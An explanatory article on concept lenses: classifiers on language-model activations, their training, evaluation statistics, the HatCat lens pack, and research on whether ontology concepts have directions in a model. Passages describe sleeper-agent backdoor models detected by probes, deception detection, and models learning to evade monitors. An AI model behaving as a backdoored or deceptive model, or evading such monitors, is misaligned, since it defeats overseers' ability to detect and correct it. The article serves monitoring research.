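# Concept lenses: small classifiers that detect named concepts in a language model's activations

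## What a concept lens is

A concept lens is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to score whether one named concept, such as Deception or Animal, is present in the text the model is reading or writing. Activations are the values the model computes for each piece of text on the way to an output. The score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The name comes from HatCat, an open-source project whose *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* is a set of 7,947 lenses for a small Google model. Researchers usually call a classifier trained on activations a probe. They have built probes for about a decade, so most of the evidence on how well lenses work comes from probing research.

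### The vector that a lens reads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it uses each vector to predict the next token by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

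In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer never replaces the vector outright. It computes something and adds the result:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the vector for one token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. At any layer, h is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

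Because attention moves information between tokens, the vector at one token can hold a lot of information about earlier words. In the sentence "Jake promised to pay her back and never meant to", the vector at the final "to" can carry information about Jake's deception, even though the word itself isn't deceptive. Taking a reading therefore means choosing a layer and a token and copying the vector h at that position.

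Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They tried both the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With the last-token vector, the probes scored well above chance at every layer. On the raw token vectors, before any layer had run, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had expected this, because at that stage the last token's vector has not yet received any information from the rest of the sentence.

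### From a vector to a score

The simplest lens is a linear lens, which is a single weighted sum:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in w and adds up the results. The bias b is one more number, which shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and turns a total of zero into exactly 0.5. For Llama-3-8B the whole lens amounts to 4,097 numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, the concept direction, and the lens measures how far h extends along it. (HatCat's own lenses are small networks with two hidden layers, so they are not linear in this sense.)

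Suppose that a model had vectors of only three numbers, and that an Animal lens had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. The model reads "The spaniel barked", and the vector at the last token is h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6). Then:

w·h + b = (2 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) − 1 = 1.3

and sigmoid(1.3) is 0.79. With a threshold of 0.5, the lens fires. For "The invoice arrived" the vector is (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), the total is −1.1 and the score is 0.25, so the lens does not fire. The threshold is a separate decision from the weights. Someone who set it at 0.8 to cut down on false alarms would miss the spaniel.

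To fit the weights, a researcher collects labelled texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, saves one vector per text, and looks for the w and b that minimize the average loss. The logistic loss on one example is −log(p) if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. The spaniel sentence, scored at 0.79, has a loss of 0.24. If its label had been "no animal", the same score would have given a loss of 1.54, because the loss grows as the classifier gives more probability to the wrong label.

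Training adjusts the lens in small steps that lower the loss, and leaves the language model unchanged. On a positive example, each step adds a multiple of h to w, in proportion to 1 − p, which is how far the score falls short of 1. One full-sized step on the spaniel sentence adds 0.21 × h to the weights and 0.21 to the bias, which raises the score from 0.79 to 0.87. On a negative example, the step goes the other way, in proportion to p. The loss has no local minima to get stuck in, so linear lenses are quick to train and easy to reproduce.

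### Where the concepts come from

A concept lens needs a concept with a name and a boundary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and adds that a network may have concepts for which people have no word. A concept lens can only cover concepts that somebody has named. One way to get a long list of names is to use an ontology, a structured list of concepts with stated relations between them, mainly "is a kind of".

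WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists at Princeton University began in 1985, is the usual source for English. It groups words into sets of near-synonyms, one set for each sense, and links the senses into chains. One such chain runs:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal

Each arrow means "is a kind of". The word "dog" also has separate entries for a frankfurter and for a contemptible man, neither of which is under "canine". A lens trained on every text that contains the letters d-o-g would detect the spelling rather than a single meaning. Each entry covers one sense and has a short definition that determines which texts count as positive examples. The chains also supply hard negative examples, such as texts about wolves for a Dog lens, because a wolf is another kind of canine.

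WordNet's creators do not describe it as an ontology, and its links contain some inconsistencies. Its chains are much better for objects and organisms than for abstractions. It is much easier to say what a conifer is a kind of than to say the same for fear or happiness. Deception, manipulation and other concepts that interest safety researchers are probably hard to classify too.

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, adds formal definitions. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (Niles and Pease) describes it as a set of definitions for general-purpose terms, on which other people can build ontologies for particular fields. SUMO uses logical statements, such as "if x is a dog, then x is a mammal", where WordNet uses links between entries. A program can draw conclusions from these statements. The project began in 2000, and its developers mapped SUMO by hand to all of English WordNet, tying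 each word sense to a formal concept (Pease and Benzmueller, *Ontology Archaeology*). None of this work involved neural networks, and whether a model has a separate direction for each entry (the linear representation hypothesis, applied to an ontology) is an empirical question.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that someone tests a lens on 1,000 texts, of which 100 contain the concept.

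| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Lens fires | 80 | 45 |
| Lens does not fire | 20 | 855 |

Consider a lens tested on 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept. It fires on 80 of those 100 and on 45 of the other 900. Its recall, the share of texts with the concept on which it fires, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of texts without the concept on which it fires, is 5%. Its precision, the share of the texts it fires on that contain the concept, is 80 of 125, or 64%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 93.5%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a lens that never fired would be right on 90% of the same texts.

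Precision depends on how common the concept is, so a lens can be precise on a test set but much less precise on texts where the concept is rarer. If the same lens, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is run on 100,000 texts of which only 100 contain the concept, it still finds 80 of them but also raises 4,995 false alarms, and its precision drops to 1.6%. False alarms also add up across a large set of lenses. If 8,000 lenses each had a false-positive rate of 5% per token, about 400 of them would fire wrongly on every token.

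Unlike all these figures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two positive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three negative texts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is good for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. A lens that gave every positive text 0.4 and every negative text 0.3 would have a perfect AUROC but would never detect the concept at a threshold of 0.5.

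It also matters where the test texts come from. Held-out text is text that the researchers kept out of training but made in the same way as the training examples. For their four concepts, Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of short passages, one with the concept and one without, modelled on sentences from old books. They used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the test. A test of this kind catches a lens that has merely memorised its examples. It does not catch a lens that has learned a habit of the generator. One of the ambition examples has a character who wants a million followers. If GPT-4o tended to give ambitious people large round numbers, a lens could learn to detect large round numbers and still pass. (The researchers matched the structure of each pair to make such giveaways less likely.)

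Out-of-distribution text comes from a different source, genre or situation than the training examples, such as real emails when the lens was trained on invented sentences. Most of the text a monitor processes in use is out-of-distribution, so a held-out score is best read as an upper estimate of how well the lens will do in use.

### From probes to monitors

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool for looking inside neural networks. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of image-classification networks to predict the image's category from that layer's activations, without letting the probes affect the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probe's error rate fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output, and it rarely rose along the way.

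A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio explained this result by saying that the network rearranges information until a simple classifier can use it. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains the same information, but a person standing in the savannah could only use the photograph. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information in a layer, so a low score does not show that the information is missing.

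The same paper also reports that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. The network had not learned anything yet, so a good probe score alone does not show that a model has learned the concept being probed.

Language researchers had started similar work around 2015. Barez and colleagues say it peaked in 2016–2019, when many studies tested whether a classifier could recover parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Most of those probes chose among several labels. A concept lens gives a single yes-or-no answer, which makes it closer to the concept activation vector, a technique from image research. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) draws the same distinction between concept activation vectors and probing. To find the vector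 for "stripes", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for other images, and uses the classifier's direction as the vector.

Using probes to watch a model while it runs is more recent. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a date in 2024, and then to follow a harmful policy. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, MacDiarmid's team took pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction, a difference in means, separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although neither the trigger nor the harmful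 behaviour appeared in the pairs. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this worked partly because the two kinds of input lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. Backdoors that arise in other ways may be less conspicuous.

The obvious alternative to such a monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's output. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that this takes too much compute when there are many concepts to watch, and that the second model has access only to the text, which is a weakness if that text is deceptive.

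### How it differs from the logit lens

The word "lens" was already used in this field for the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. A language model multiplies the vector from its last layer by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer and shows which tokens score highest. When GPT-2 was given "GPT-3, an aut", for example, "oreceptor" scored highest in the middle layers and "oregressive" in the later ones.

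The logit lens uses arithmetic similar to that of a linear lens. The output matrix has one row of weights per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h, so the logit lens is rather like 50,257 linear lenses at once. But the model learns these weights during its training in next-token prediction, so nobody labels examples or trains a classifier for a concept. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no row of its own.

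Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), they introduced the tuned lens, which uses a trained correction for each layer to convert its vectors into a form the output matrix can decode. The training target is still the model's own prediction. Like the logit lens and the more recent Jacobian lens, the tuned lens outputs a list of tokens.

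Such a list may be enough to detect a word that the model is about to write. But a model partway through a lie may be about to write "the", in which case the logit lens would show "the", while a Deception lens, if it works, would give a high score for deception.

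## A released set of lenses for about 8,000 ontology concepts

HatCat's website credits the project to Possum Hodgkin, an "experience architect for AI governance", and also lists Kaouthar El Bairi, an AI safety researcher. HatCat is meant to let people watch a language model's concepts as it writes, steer the model away from dangerous ones, and eventually base rules and agreements on the readings. The code is in the public domain, and the website encourages others to train their own lenses. HatCat applies one short training recipe to thousands of concepts, far more than anyone could check by hand.

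### Concept packs and lens packs

HatCat keeps its concepts separate from its classifiers. A concept pack lists concepts and their places in a hierarchy. It contains no trained weights, so it can be reused with different models. A lens pack contains the classifiers for one model. Each new model needs newly trained lenses because a lens only works in the activation space it was trained on. A lens for Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that HatCat used, takes a vector of 2,560 numbers, so it can't accept one from Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096. Two models with vectors of the same length would still arrange their concepts differently.

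*sumo-wordnet-v4* is a concept pack with 7,269 concepts at five levels:

| Level | Contents | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Domains | 5 |
| 1 | Top-level categories | 56 |
| 2 | Abstract concepts | 1,037 |
| 3 | Specific concepts | 2,069 |
| 4 | Concrete instances | 4,102 |

The five domains are minds and agents, created things, the physical world, living things, and information. Nine of the concepts are HatCat's own additions for AI safety. They include FalsePersonaState (a persona that masks true beliefs), FawnResponsePattern (appeasing behaviour) and EmergentGodhead (beliefs focused on the singularity). These are much harder to label than a concept such as conifers. Another, LockedInSilenceState, stands for the "systematic suppression of reasoning". It isn't obvious what a clear positive example of that would look like, or whether language models have such a state.

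The released lens pack has 7,947 lenses, which the website rounds to both "~8,000" and "8,000+". That is 678 more than the number of concepts in *sumo-wordnet-v4*, but the two figures need not match because HatCat trained the lenses on a different concept pack, called first-light. The lenses are for the pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B, which continues whatever text it receives. Google also released an instruction-tuned version, which answers questions as an assistant. The extra training changed the model's weights, so the lenses would need to be tested on that version before anyone relied on them there.

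HatCat's documents use the word "layer" for both a level of the hierarchy and a layer of the model. The lens pack's card lists "Layers 0-6", and the file for the Deception lens is in a folder called layer4. These numbers more likely refer to levels of the hierarchy, because *sumo-wordnet-v4* numbers the files for its levels in the same way. First-light would then have seven levels, while *sumo-wordnet-v4* has five. If the numbers referred to the model's layers, the lenses would cover only the first fifth of the network, since the documentation for Gemma gives this model 34 layers.

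According to the card, each lens reads one specific layer of the model, but the card does not specify which. The instruction-tuned version of the same model has 34 layers, and *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) saved 35 vectors from it for each prompt, one from before the first layer and one after each layer.

### The training recipe

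HatCat takes each concept from the ontology and, in the words of its website, lets "the model define each concept in its own words". For Conifer, Gemma might write that it is a tree with cones and needle-like leaves. HatCat then trains each lens on 50 positive and 50 negative examples and tests it on 20 of each, which comes to 794,700 training examples and 317,880 test examples for the whole pack. Few research groups could afford to pay people to write or label that many.

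The drawback is that errors in the model's descriptions carry over to the lenses. A small model can probably describe a conifer well, but PropheticCognition, another of the nine safety concepts, much more vaguely. If its description is wrong, the training examples will be wrong too. If the test examples come from the same description, they will have the same errors, and the lens will pass the test despite having learned the wrong concept.

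A definition of deception also mentions lying and misleading, whereas a deceptive email usually avoids the subject. A lens could therefore learn to detect discussion of deception and miss the email. The broad concepts near the top of the hierarchy may have a similar problem. Fifty examples cannot cover all living things, and a lens trained on general remarks about organisms might not fire on "The spaniel barked".

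The choice of negative examples matters just as much. The card gives their number but not their source. If HatCat drew them at random from the other concepts, most would be very easy to reject. For example, a Dog lens might also fire on wolves, foxes and eight other close relatives of the dog. Twenty negatives drawn at random from a list of 7,947 concepts would include at least one of those ten only about 2.5% of the time, so the lens would nearly always get a perfect score on the negatives. Negatives chosen from the dog's close relatives in the hierarchy would expose the fault.

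The card describes the validation mode as "falloff", which "tests generalization across model layers". This probably means that HatCat trains a lens at one layer, runs it on activations from nearby layers, and measures how quickly its performance drops. The residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so a lens that detects something stable should keep working for a few layers. This test could catch a lens that depends on a quirk of one layer, but not one that depends on a quirk of the examples, because that quirk would be in the activations at every layer.

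### How large a lens is

Each released lens is what the card calls a three-layer MLP: it turns the 2,560 input numbers into 128, then into 64, and then into a single score. Each of the 128 numbers in the first step is a weighted sum of the whole input vector, passed through a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next step does the same with the 128 results. The parameters add up as follows:

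- input to 128: 2,560 × 128 weights + 128 biases = 327,808
- 128 to 64: 128 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 8,256
- 64 to 1: 64 weights + 1 bias = 65

The total is 336,129, which is 131 times the size of a linear lens for the same model. At two bytes per parameter, the format in which HatCat stores the pack, the two compare like this:

| | Linear lens | Released lens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per lens | 2,561 | 336,129 |
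| Storage per lens | 5 kB | 672 kB |
| Parameters in 7,947 lenses | 20 million | 2.67 billion |
| Storage for 7,947 lenses | 41 MB | 5.3 GB |

The card lists the pack at about 5.1 GB, close to the calculated figure. This size also confirms that each lens reads the vector from a single layer, because a lens that read vectors from three layers would be nearly three times as large.

Together, the lenses are almost as large as the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.2 billion parameters for Gemma 3 4B, excluding its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and its image encoder. Running all 7,947 lenses on every token would take roughly 80% as much arithmetic as running the model's layers. If the lenses were linear, they would add less than 1% to the model's arithmetic.

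In return, a small network can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Imagine activations of only two numbers, x and y, and a concept that is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line has the first two points on one side and the other two on the other. A network with two hidden values can solve the problem. Let the first be x + y, and let the second be x + y − 1, with negative values replaced by zero. The score

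(first value) − 2 × (second value)

is then 1 at both points where the concept is present and 0 at both points where it is absent.

Unlike a linear lens, however, the network has no single concept direction. Raising x and y raises the score at (0.4, 0.4) but lowers it at (0.8, 0.8). This complicates HatCat's plans for steering, because the website proposes to suppress or amplify concepts with "the same directions used for detection". With a released lens, the system would have to compute a new direction for each activation or get one by another method, such as a difference in means.

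### Why any 100 examples are easy to separate

In 2,560 dimensions, a linear lens can nearly always sort its 100 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so perfect training accuracy is very little evidence that it has learned the concept.

For example, a straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper under any of the eight ways of labelling them "present" or "absent", as long as the points don't all lie on one line. This isn't true of four points, as the example with (0, 0) and (1, 1) showed. In three dimensions, a plane can likewise separate four points under any labelling. In general, d dimensions are enough for d + 1 points, so 2,560 dimensions are enough for 2,561.

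The same result follows from counting equations. Give each positive example a target of +1 and each negative example a target of −1, and look for weights that hit every target exactly:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, 2, … 100

That is 100 equations with 2,561 unknowns (2,560 weights and the bias). Unless some of the activation vectors are combinations of the others, the equations have a solution for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels. Even if the texts were labeled by coin toss, a linear lens could learn to separate heads from tails without a mistake.

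Real activations are less spread out than random points, and some of the 2,560 dimensions may go almost unused. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) points out that when data don't fill the whole space, the number of dimensions they fill (their rank) determines how many examples a linear model can fit. But 100 examples need only about 100 dimensions, or 4% of the total.

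*RAPTOR* (2026) checked how often this happens with small training sets from language models. The researchers tried to separate the positive from the negative training examples in six datasets, on subjects such as sarcasm, hate speech and facts about cities, at each of 28 layers. They succeeded in 152 of 168 cases. They used the real labels, and the fitting procedure did not always converge, so they treat the count as a rough indication.

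A network with hidden layers has even more freedom to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image classifiers could learn completely random labels for their training images with no change to the training settings. Those classifiers had far more training examples than a HatCat lens, which has 100 examples and 3,361 parameters for each one.

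The 100 equations leave 2,461 dimensions of possible solutions that all fit the training examples perfectly, and some of these solutions may still track the concept very well. Only tests on other text can show whether training has found one that does.

*To See or To Please* (2026) shows that testing on held-out examples can distinguish a probe that detects a real signal from one that has only fit its training labels. As a simple control task, the researchers took 1,000 activation vectors from each of three models that process both images and text, and randomly gave half of the vectors one label and half the other. Probes trained on these labels had an average accuracy between 47.8% and 48.6% on held-out examples, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. The same method reached at least 99% accuracy at detecting whether the model had received a real image. The 40 test examples are therefore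 the informative part of HatCat's recipe.

### What 40 test examples can show

Forty examples are enough to detect a lens that has learned nothing, because a lens that guessed at random would get at least 30 right only about once in 900 tries. If all 7,947 lenses in the pack guessed at random, about nine would score that well by luck.

They are not enough to measure how often a good lens gives false alarms. Only the 20 negatives bear on that. Suppose that a lens fires on none of them. If its true false-positive rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability drops to 5%:

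(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A lens that makes no errors on its 20 negatives could still fire on up to 14% of texts without the concept. With one false alarm among the 20, that bound rises to about 22%. Similarly, a lens that detects all 20 positives could have a true recall as low as 86%.

The test also can't separate the good lenses from the rest. If every lens in the pack had an actual false-positive rate of 5%, about 36% of them, or 2,850 lenses, would still produce no false positives on their 20 negative examples, despite being no better than the others.

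The pack as a whole is easier to measure than a single lens, because the tests of all the lenses together contain 158,940 negatives, enough to estimate the average false-positive rate precisely on text of this kind. That average would help anyone deciding whether to run the whole pack, though the Deception lens could be bad even if the average were good. The card does not report the average or any other measure of accuracy.

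The more lenses are running, the lower their false-positive rate has to be. At a rate of 1%, 7,947 lenses produce about 79 false alarms per token, or nearly 40,000 over a 500-token answer. To get down to one false alarm per token, the average rate would have to be about 0.013%. Confirming a rate that low for a single lens would take about 24,000 negative examples without a false alarm, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%.

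Someone who watches only the Deception lens gets far fewer alarms, but its precision will still be low if deception is rare. If deception occurs in 1 token in 1,000, and the lens has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 tokens, a precision of about 9%. Improving the recall to 100% would hardly change the precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The false-positive rate is therefore the most valuable thing to know about a lens for a rare concept, and 20 negatives are far too few to measure it.

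### Speed, suppression and deception

HatCat's website claims a latency under 25 milliseconds for more than 8,000 concepts, a memory requirement under 1 GB and a suppression rate of 94%. It also describes a method for detecting deception. It cites no test for the figures or the method.

The latency of 25 milliseconds is plausible. Running every lens in that time requires reading 5.3 GB of weights from memory at about 214 GB per second, which a good graphics card can do. The website doesn't list the hardware or specify whether the latency is for one token.

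The memory figure is harder to reconcile with the website's statement that "every lens watches activations" as the model writes, because one gigabyte has room for only about 1,490 of the released lenses, fewer than one in five. The card for *sumo-wordnet-v4* mentions "hierarchical lens loading", which probably explains the discrepancy. The system may keep the lenses for broad concepts in memory and load those for narrower concepts only when the parent concept's lens fires. Lenses for the 1,098 concepts in the top three levels of that pack would take up 0.74 GB.

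Loading lenses this way would also reduce false alarms, since fewer lenses would be running at any moment. But if the system worked strictly from the top down, a miss high in the hierarchy would hide every concept below it. The system would detect a concept at level 4 only if four broader lenses fired first, followed by the concept's own lens. If recall were 95% at each level and misses were independent, the system would find the concept 77% of the time.

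The website does not define the 94% suppression. It could mean that the model wrote about the concept 94% less often, which would be impressive, or that the lens's own score fell by 94%, which is easy to achieve. For a linear lens, subtracting c × w from the activations lowers the lens's total by c × (w·w), whatever the model then writes. The Animal lens from the previous section has weights (2, −1, 0.5), so w·w is 5.25. Subtracting half of w from the vector for "The spaniel barked" lowers the total from 1.3 to about −1.3 and the score from 0.79 to 0.21. The lens no longer fires, but the model may well keep writing about the spaniel. A convincing test would have people or a separate classifier judge the output, and check that the model still wrote sensibly.

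To detect deception, HatCat uses two sets of lenses. Activation lenses score what the model is "thinking", text lenses score what it is writing, and HatCat counts a significant disagreement between them as deception. This has some appeal because a competent lie contains no sign of deception in its wording. A Deception lens that fired on the activations while the text appeared honest would be valuable evidence.

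However, the two sets of lenses can disagree for many other reasons. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 79 activation lenses fire wrongly on each token, and most of these would conflict with correct text lenses. Even lenses that were always right would sometimes disagree, because a model may represent a concept several words before writing it, or represent one answer and then output another. Writing a villain in a novel or replying tactfully to a bad poem would probably also make the activations differ from the text.

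The method could also miss real deception. If a model writes that a bridge is safe despite having information that it isn't, the lenses for Bridge and Safety may well fire on both the activations and the text. The two sets of concepts would then match even though the claim is false, and the method would catch the lie only if the Deception lens could detect something that the text leaves unsaid.

Testing this is difficult for any detector. Smith and Chughtai (2025) study strategic deception, in which a model misleads people on purpose to achieve a goal. They argue that it is hard to test whether a detection method would work on real cases without examples of such deception that researchers are reasonably confident in. Some researchers have studied lying instead, which they define as stating something that the model itself believes to be false. Lying is easier to set up, but it excludes cases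 where a model misleads people with true statements. The same difficulty applies to HatCat's 20 positive test examples for Deception, and a set of definitions and descriptions would not overcome it.

HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web*, a plan for a system of AI oversight that runs from activations up to treaties between AI agents, acknowledges that "This doesn't guarantee safety—nothing does". It argues for having many lenses on the grounds that a model can learn to evade one set, but each additional set makes evasion harder. That is reasonable if different people train the sets in different ways and the sets fail on different inputs. The 7,947 lenses in the released pack all came from the same recipe and the same model, so a weakness in the recipe could affect all of them.

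## Whether ontology concepts have directions in a model

HatCat's recipe assumes that a concept from a human-made list also exists in a model's activations, in a form that a small classifier can detect. Nobody designed language models around WordNet, so this could easily be false. Researchers have found directions for most of the broad WordNet categories they have checked. But most checks used isolated words or very short prompts, and the results are weaker for abstract concepts.

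### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, gave it a precise form. In their definition, a vector v represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of v to the model's final vector h has two effects:

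- It raises the probability that the output expresses the concept.
- It leaves other concepts alone. These include concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the output is in French or English, and narrower concepts within the same category.

Pushing h along the Animal direction should therefore make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds.

A linear lens requires much less than this. Its total, w·h + b, only has to be above zero on most texts with the concept and below zero on most texts without it. Adding w to the activations need not change what the model writes, and if it does, it may affect other concepts too. A direction that mixed Animal with Outdoors might make a decent Animal lens on ordinary text but would steer poorly. So a concept can have a good lens even if the full hypothesis is false for it, and HatCat's nonlinear lenses require even less than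 linear ones.

### A vector for each WordNet category

Park and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the rows of the output matrix. Since a token's score is the dot product of its row g with h, adding v to h changes the gap between two tokens' scores by

v·g(first token) − v·g(second token)

whatever the text was. If pushing toward Animal must not favour "dog" over "cat", both rows need the same dot product with the Animal vector. All animal words should then have one value on that vector and all other words a lower one, which a shift of the origin can set to zero.

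Similar reasoning predicts that the vector for a child concept, such as Bird, is the vector for its parent, Animal, plus a perpendicular vector. Pushing the model toward Animal must not change how likely birds are relative to other animals, so the Animal vector has to be at right angles to the difference between the Bird and Animal vectors. In two dimensions, Animal could be (2, 0), Bird (2, 1) and Mammal (2, −1). Bird minus Animal is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero.

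To estimate the vectors, the researchers collected the words under each WordNet category, with their plurals, tenses and capitalised forms. They kept categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, an older Google model with 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. That left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They first whitened the rows, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. They then used a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

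v ∝ C⁻¹m

Here m is the average row for the category's words, and C is the covariance matrix of those rows, which describes how they vary around that average. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives less weight to directions in which the rows vary more.

They fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%, on a scale where a perfect member would score 1 and a non-member 0. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something the category's words share, rather than just overfitting the training words. Llama-3-8B gave similar results for nouns. Scores were more spread out when the plain average m replaced v, which is slight evidence against building lenses from a difference in means.

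The team also calculated the effect of pushing from Plant toward Animal. The log-odds of animal words relative to plant words rose by 5.1, while those of reptile words relative to mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. The changes behind that second average had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal by more than three. The calculation also used vectors fitted to all the words, including the ones it measured.

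These results are more about the vocabulary than about text. A name of several tokens, such as "polar bear", has no row of its own, and "bat" has a single row for both the animal and the sports equipment. A lens reads h, which depends on the context, often well before the last layer. Park and colleagues' whitening method works only at the last layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

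### Whether the right angles reflect meaning

In 2,048 dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so right angles alone are poor evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that these angles occur practically everywhere, even where they should not.

Park and colleagues' later controls bear out part of this complaint. Shuffled rows also produced right angles, because every word in a child category is in its parent category too. Suppose that the rows are random, mutually perpendicular vectors of squared length d, and that the parent has N words. The dot product of the child's average with the parent's average is d/N. The dot product of the parent's average with itself is also d/N. Therefore

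(child − parent)·parent = d/N − d/N = 0

whatever the words mean.

To avoid this, the researchers drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the child's list was no longer fully contained in the parent's. With shuffled rows, the dot product of the two averages drops to 0.7d/N, where N is now the size of the parent's sample, and the right angle disappears. If the parent has three times as many words as the child, the cosine is about −0.19, close to the paper's −0.2. With the real rows, the cosine stayed near zero.

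The critics had also given Sadness and Joy as another example of the right angle, although neither is a kind of the other. Park replied that the critics had not estimated a vector for Joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between the Sadness vector and the difference between the Sadness and Joy vectors was 0.68, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0.

This answers the objection fairly well, but Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared without whitening. Whitening changes the angles between lenses, so lenses trained on ordinary activations may not be at right angles. It doesn't affect which words a linear lens can separate, because the lens's weights can compensate for the rescaling.

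### Hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the geometry to how often words occur together. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". Nava and Wyart scored how often pairs of words co-occur, relative to chance, and found that the average score declines roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between the words. Their fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links, so each extra link cuts the average score by about 71%.

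Older word vectors, such as those from word2vec, essentially come from the main axes (eigenvectors) of a table of these scores. For three words, the fitted curve gives this table:

| | organism | plant | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| plant | 0.57 | 1.97 | 0.17 |
| animal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.97 |

Multiplying the table by (0, 1, −1) gives (0, 1.80, −1.80), the same vector 1.80 times as long. The vector is therefore one of the table's axes, and it separates plants from animals. Nava and Wyart proved that in larger symmetrical trees the leading splits run from broad to narrow, separating plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees.

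They compared these predictions with word2vec vectors and with Gemma-2B's output matrix, using trees of 15 words sampled from many parts of WordNet. Both matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also had nearly the same right angles that Park and colleagues measured. The geometry is therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

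This partly helps lenses, because any model trained on ordinary text should pick up similar statistics, and with them directions for many ontology concepts. But a Bird direction learned from these statistics may also respond to nests, feathers and binoculars. The theory does not cover ambiguous words, which Nava and Wyart left out, or how a transformer adjusts a word's vector to its context.

### Longer names and earlier layers

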